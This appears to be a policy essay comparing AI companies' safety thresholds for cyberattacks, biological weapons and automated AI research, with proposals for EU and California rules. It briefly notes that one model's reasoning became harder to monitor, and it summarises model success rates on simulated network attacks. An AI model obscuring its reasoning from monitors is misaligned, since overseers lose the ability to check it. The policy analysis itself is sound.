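A common minimum could rule out a 60-point trigger, whereas a form would only list it beside a 20-point one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes shared minimums and shared ways of measuring them, while leaving companies free to be stricter. The paper compares the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research.

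The companies differ most on cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's depends on the outcome, "additional expected harm at severe scale", so a model can reach one threshold without reaching the other. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold, because version 3.0 dropped a category that earlier versions had left undefined.

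This made a practical difference in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified it as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 attempts without reaching any threshold in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic still restricted access to the model, although its policy had no cyber threshold that required this.

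#### Converting thresholds into expected harm

To compare thresholds of different kinds, Anterola and colleagues convert them into expected harm per year. For each type of attack:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

For example, they assume that without AI there are 80 million attempts a year to steal passwords and take over accounts, that 10% succeed, and that each success costs $10,000. The total harm is then $80 billion a year. A model that increased the number of attempts by a tenth would add $8 billion. They then multiply the added harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public interface, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for a model that anyone can download. An access scheme with a factor of 0.05 would reduce the $8 billion to $400 million.

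Public access to a model like Mythos Preview would cause about $68 billion of extra harm a year, according to one estimate that adds up ten types of attack. To bring that harm below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level.

These totals are very uncertain. Most of the inputs are the researchers' own estimates, and the researchers left out AI's benefits for defenders. SB 53's $1 billion figure also applies to a single incident, whereas most of the $68 billion comes from many small crimes. The researchers acknowledge these limits and do not base their proposed minimum on the dollar figures.

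#### The proposed cyber minimum

One proposal is to require stronger safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack at all, which no model had done before 2026. The test would specify the software around the model, the number of trials and a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). Models succeed more often when they can work for longer, so without a fixed budget, a developer could keep a model below the threshold by running a short test.

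A single lucky success can trigger the proposed safeguards, which the researchers meant to prevent. They require the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to be above zero, but it is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would therefore trigger the safeguards in about 10% of ten-trial tests and 63% of hundred-trial tests. Requiring the lower end to exceed 2% would fix this for ten trials, since the lower end is 0.25% after one success and 2.5% after two.

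#### Why there is no biological minimum yet

The three companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons are worded similarly, and all concern help for people with limited expertise or resources. Anterola and colleagues still could not derive a usable minimum. No single existing test covers the whole process, has been validated by several organizations, and is still hard for current models. Almost no sophisticated attacks have occurred, so there is little to check an estimate against.

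The researchers treat an attack as a chain of stages and multiply the chances of success at each. If an untrained person would get through the planning stage half the time, even perfect help with planning could at most double the overall chance of success, because the practical stages would be just as hard. Many current tests measure planning knowledge, so high scores may be weak evidence of the overall risk. The researchers warn that laboratory automation is making the practical stages easier too.

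Similar wording is also a weak basis for a common rule if companies can't apply it. Anthropic wrote of its lower threshold that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes". It also wrote that "many models already" give the "significant help" described in its higher threshold, if that threshold is read literally. Outsiders are unlikely to be able to apply the word "significant" if the company that wrote it can't do so with confidence.

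The researchers do specify what a biological minimum should eventually look like. Under their specification, the clause might read:

> Independent experts estimate how much the model raises an untrained person's chance of success at each stage, and a simulation combines their estimates. If the overall chance at least doubles in more than a tenth of the simulation runs, mainly because the model helps with the practical stages, we will not release the model until its filters block at least 95% of test requests. Until there is an agreed procedure for these estimates, we will use our own trial and its 20-point trigger.

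For now, only the last sentence would have any effect, and a reckless developer could still write 60 there.

#### Automated AI research

The third threshold was easier to derive. Anthropic's threshold involves AI progress at double the normal rate, which produces 12 extra months of progress over a year. OpenAI's involves five times the normal rate for "several months", which produces four extra months of progress each month, or 12 in three months. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose five times the normal rate for at least three months, measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos Preview represented progress at about 2.7 times the earlier rate, so it would not have reached this threshold.

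The two thresholds match only in that case. A company that progressed steadily at three times the normal rate would gain 24 extra months in a year, twice the amount considered dangerous under the proposal, and would never trigger it. Counting the extra months gained within any year would work better than setting a minimum speed. The researchers deliberately chose the least demanding of the companies' thresholds so that all three could accept it, which is the main drawback of reaching a common standard by agreement.

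Nobody could enforce these minimums today. SB 53 penalizes a developer for departing from its own framework, not from a shared standard, so a common threshold would require a revised EU Code or a new state law.

### A public list of judgment calls

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, thinks fixed safety standards are too optimistic because the technology changes so quickly. She proposes that the next version of the Code include a taxonomy, a public list of the points in a model's life at which developers make choices that science alone can't settle. The AI Office would own the list. Developers could choose as they liked at each point, but would have to report what they chose and why.

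One of her examples comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a request during a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have done the task. OpenAI preferred to overestimate the danger rather than miss it. The choice was sensible and OpenAI disclosed it, but OpenAI did not distinguish it in the report from a purely technical matter. OpenAI also released the model although its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and no test could have determined how much loss of monitoring was acceptable.

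For the biological weapons clause, the taxonomy might require an addition like this:

> If the model refuses to help a participant, we leave that person out of the average, because we would rather overestimate the danger than miss it. We recruit people without biology training, and accept that the trial shows little about experts. We set the trigger at 20 points instead of 15 because we thought 15 would delay too many useful models. Our head of safety made these choices.

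The sentence about the trigger is the most valuable because it shows that the company weighed safety against delay. The Code already requires developers to justify their risk tiers, but a long technical justification can omit this trade-off. If every developer had to answer the same question, the AI Office could identify the outlier.

The taxonomy would expose a reckless choice but not prevent it. It could also create a lot of paperwork, since Martino Lena estimates that a model's safety depends on dozens of such decisions. The AI Office would have to keep the list short, or important choices could be hard to find among trivial ones. Martino Lena's third example, Anthropic's decision not to give the UK's AI Security Institute early access to Mythos 5.1, doesn't really need a taxonomy. A form could include a field for listing the outside bodies that tested the model before release.

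### How the EU could revise its rules

The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission, so the first review is due by mid-2027. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reported that experts who helped draft the Code's sections on risk asked for a mechanism for regular reviews as soon as the Code came out. A template or taxonomy could be added to the Code in such a review. The AI Office could define "measurable" sooner, because it can issue guidance on the Code's concepts at any time. The Commission's study of Commitment 8 shows that a short, general measure can produce a detailed checklist without any change to the measure's text.

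Technical standards may eventually replace the Code. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers can rely on the Code only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that follows such a standard benefits from a legal presumption that it complies with the duties the standard covers. The lawyer Fabian Teichmann recommends that European and international bodies develop standards to support the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The biological weapons clause could then be very short:

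> We assess biological risk under sections 4 to 7 of the harmonised standard, and apply the safeguards in its Annex B.

A rule that refers to a technical standard would be as exact as the standard itself. But standards bodies usually take years to finish a standard, and they depend heavily on experts from the industry. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) argues that AI providers, not regulators, increasingly set the standards against which their own systems are measured. If a committee wrote a vague word such as "significant" into a harmonised standard, that wording would gain legal protection.

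### California's narrow review and its wider one

California's official process for updating SB 53 covers the definitions that determine who must write a framework, but not what the framework must contain. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the Department of Technology must send the legislature recommendations every year, starting by January 1, 2027, on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change these definitions by rule, but the final law leaves any change to the legislature.

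In November 2026, California published recommendations from a broader review that Governor Newsom had ordered, with advice from four outside experts. The main recommendation is that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under such standards, California could reject a 60-point trigger instead of only requiring the developer to describe its approach.

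The legislature would have to make most of these changes. On December 7, members introduced several bills for 2027. In *RTFB*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks one of them, AB 1, would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place".

### The case against more detail

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma": governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, the 2025 expert report that Newsom commissioned, responded with a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government checks their claims.

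Opponents of detailed rules can point out that the first half of that approach trusts companies to decide how to manage risk. But nobody can verify a promise of "appropriate safeguards". Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented the July 2025 amendments to SB 53 as building on the expert report, and that month's version of the bill required "specific detail". Ziosi and colleagues treat the right level of detail as a choice California still has to make.

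#### Immature science

This objection is serious, because attempts to find a common biological threshold have failed. If a state set a number now, it would probably choose a poor one, and companies might then treat compliance with it as proof of safety.

The immaturity of the science is a better argument against a number set by the state than against one set by each company. A company that releases a model has already decided, in private and with the same immature science, that the risk is acceptable. If it publishes a provisional trigger of 20 points and later explains why it moved to 15, other companies and regulators learn far more than they would if it had used the word "significant" both times. SB 53 aims to generate evidence for future policy, and exact but provisional commitments serve that aim well.

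#### Metrics that age quickly

The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53's limited scope but warns that its threshold of 10^26 training operations will become a worse measure of the capability it was meant to capture. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that pace, a developer four years from now could match today's 10^26 model with an eighth of the computing power, and the law would not cover the new model. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) raises a similar concern about fixed definitions.

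Tests can become outdated even faster. Models already solve about 93% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, so Anterola and colleagues rejected it as a basis for their cyber threshold.

The best approach is to keep specific numbers out of the statute. The law can require every framework to have a trigger, but leave the trigger itself to the framework or to guidance, which are much easier to change. It could also make each test expire after a year, so that the developer has to confirm or replace it.

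#### Help for attackers

A company that publishes an 18-point result next to its 20-point trigger tells attackers that the model is nearly dangerous and has only ordinary filters. Published test questions could also end up in training data, which would make the test unreliable.

Developers can keep the questions and the known weaknesses of their filters confidential and show them to a regulator or auditor. The 18-point result is harder to deal with, and keeping it secret would give little protection, since attackers can test the model themselves. Strengthening the filters in stages, for example at 10, 15 and 20 points, would be safer, because a model just below the top trigger would already have good protection.

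#### Safety work as form-filling

Detailed rules could also shift safety staff from testing models to paperwork. Martino Lena observes that a provider can already meet the Code's requirements while disclosing little, and more detailed requirements would not necessarily change that. The Code's drafters dropped some of their performance indicators for a related reason.

Lawmakers can reduce this burden by requiring developers to be exact only about decisions that could stop or delay a release. A developer with four risks and two thresholds for each would fill in eight tables like the one above, which would take perhaps six pages. It could describe its safety culture and staff training in ordinary prose, because testable commitments would add little there.
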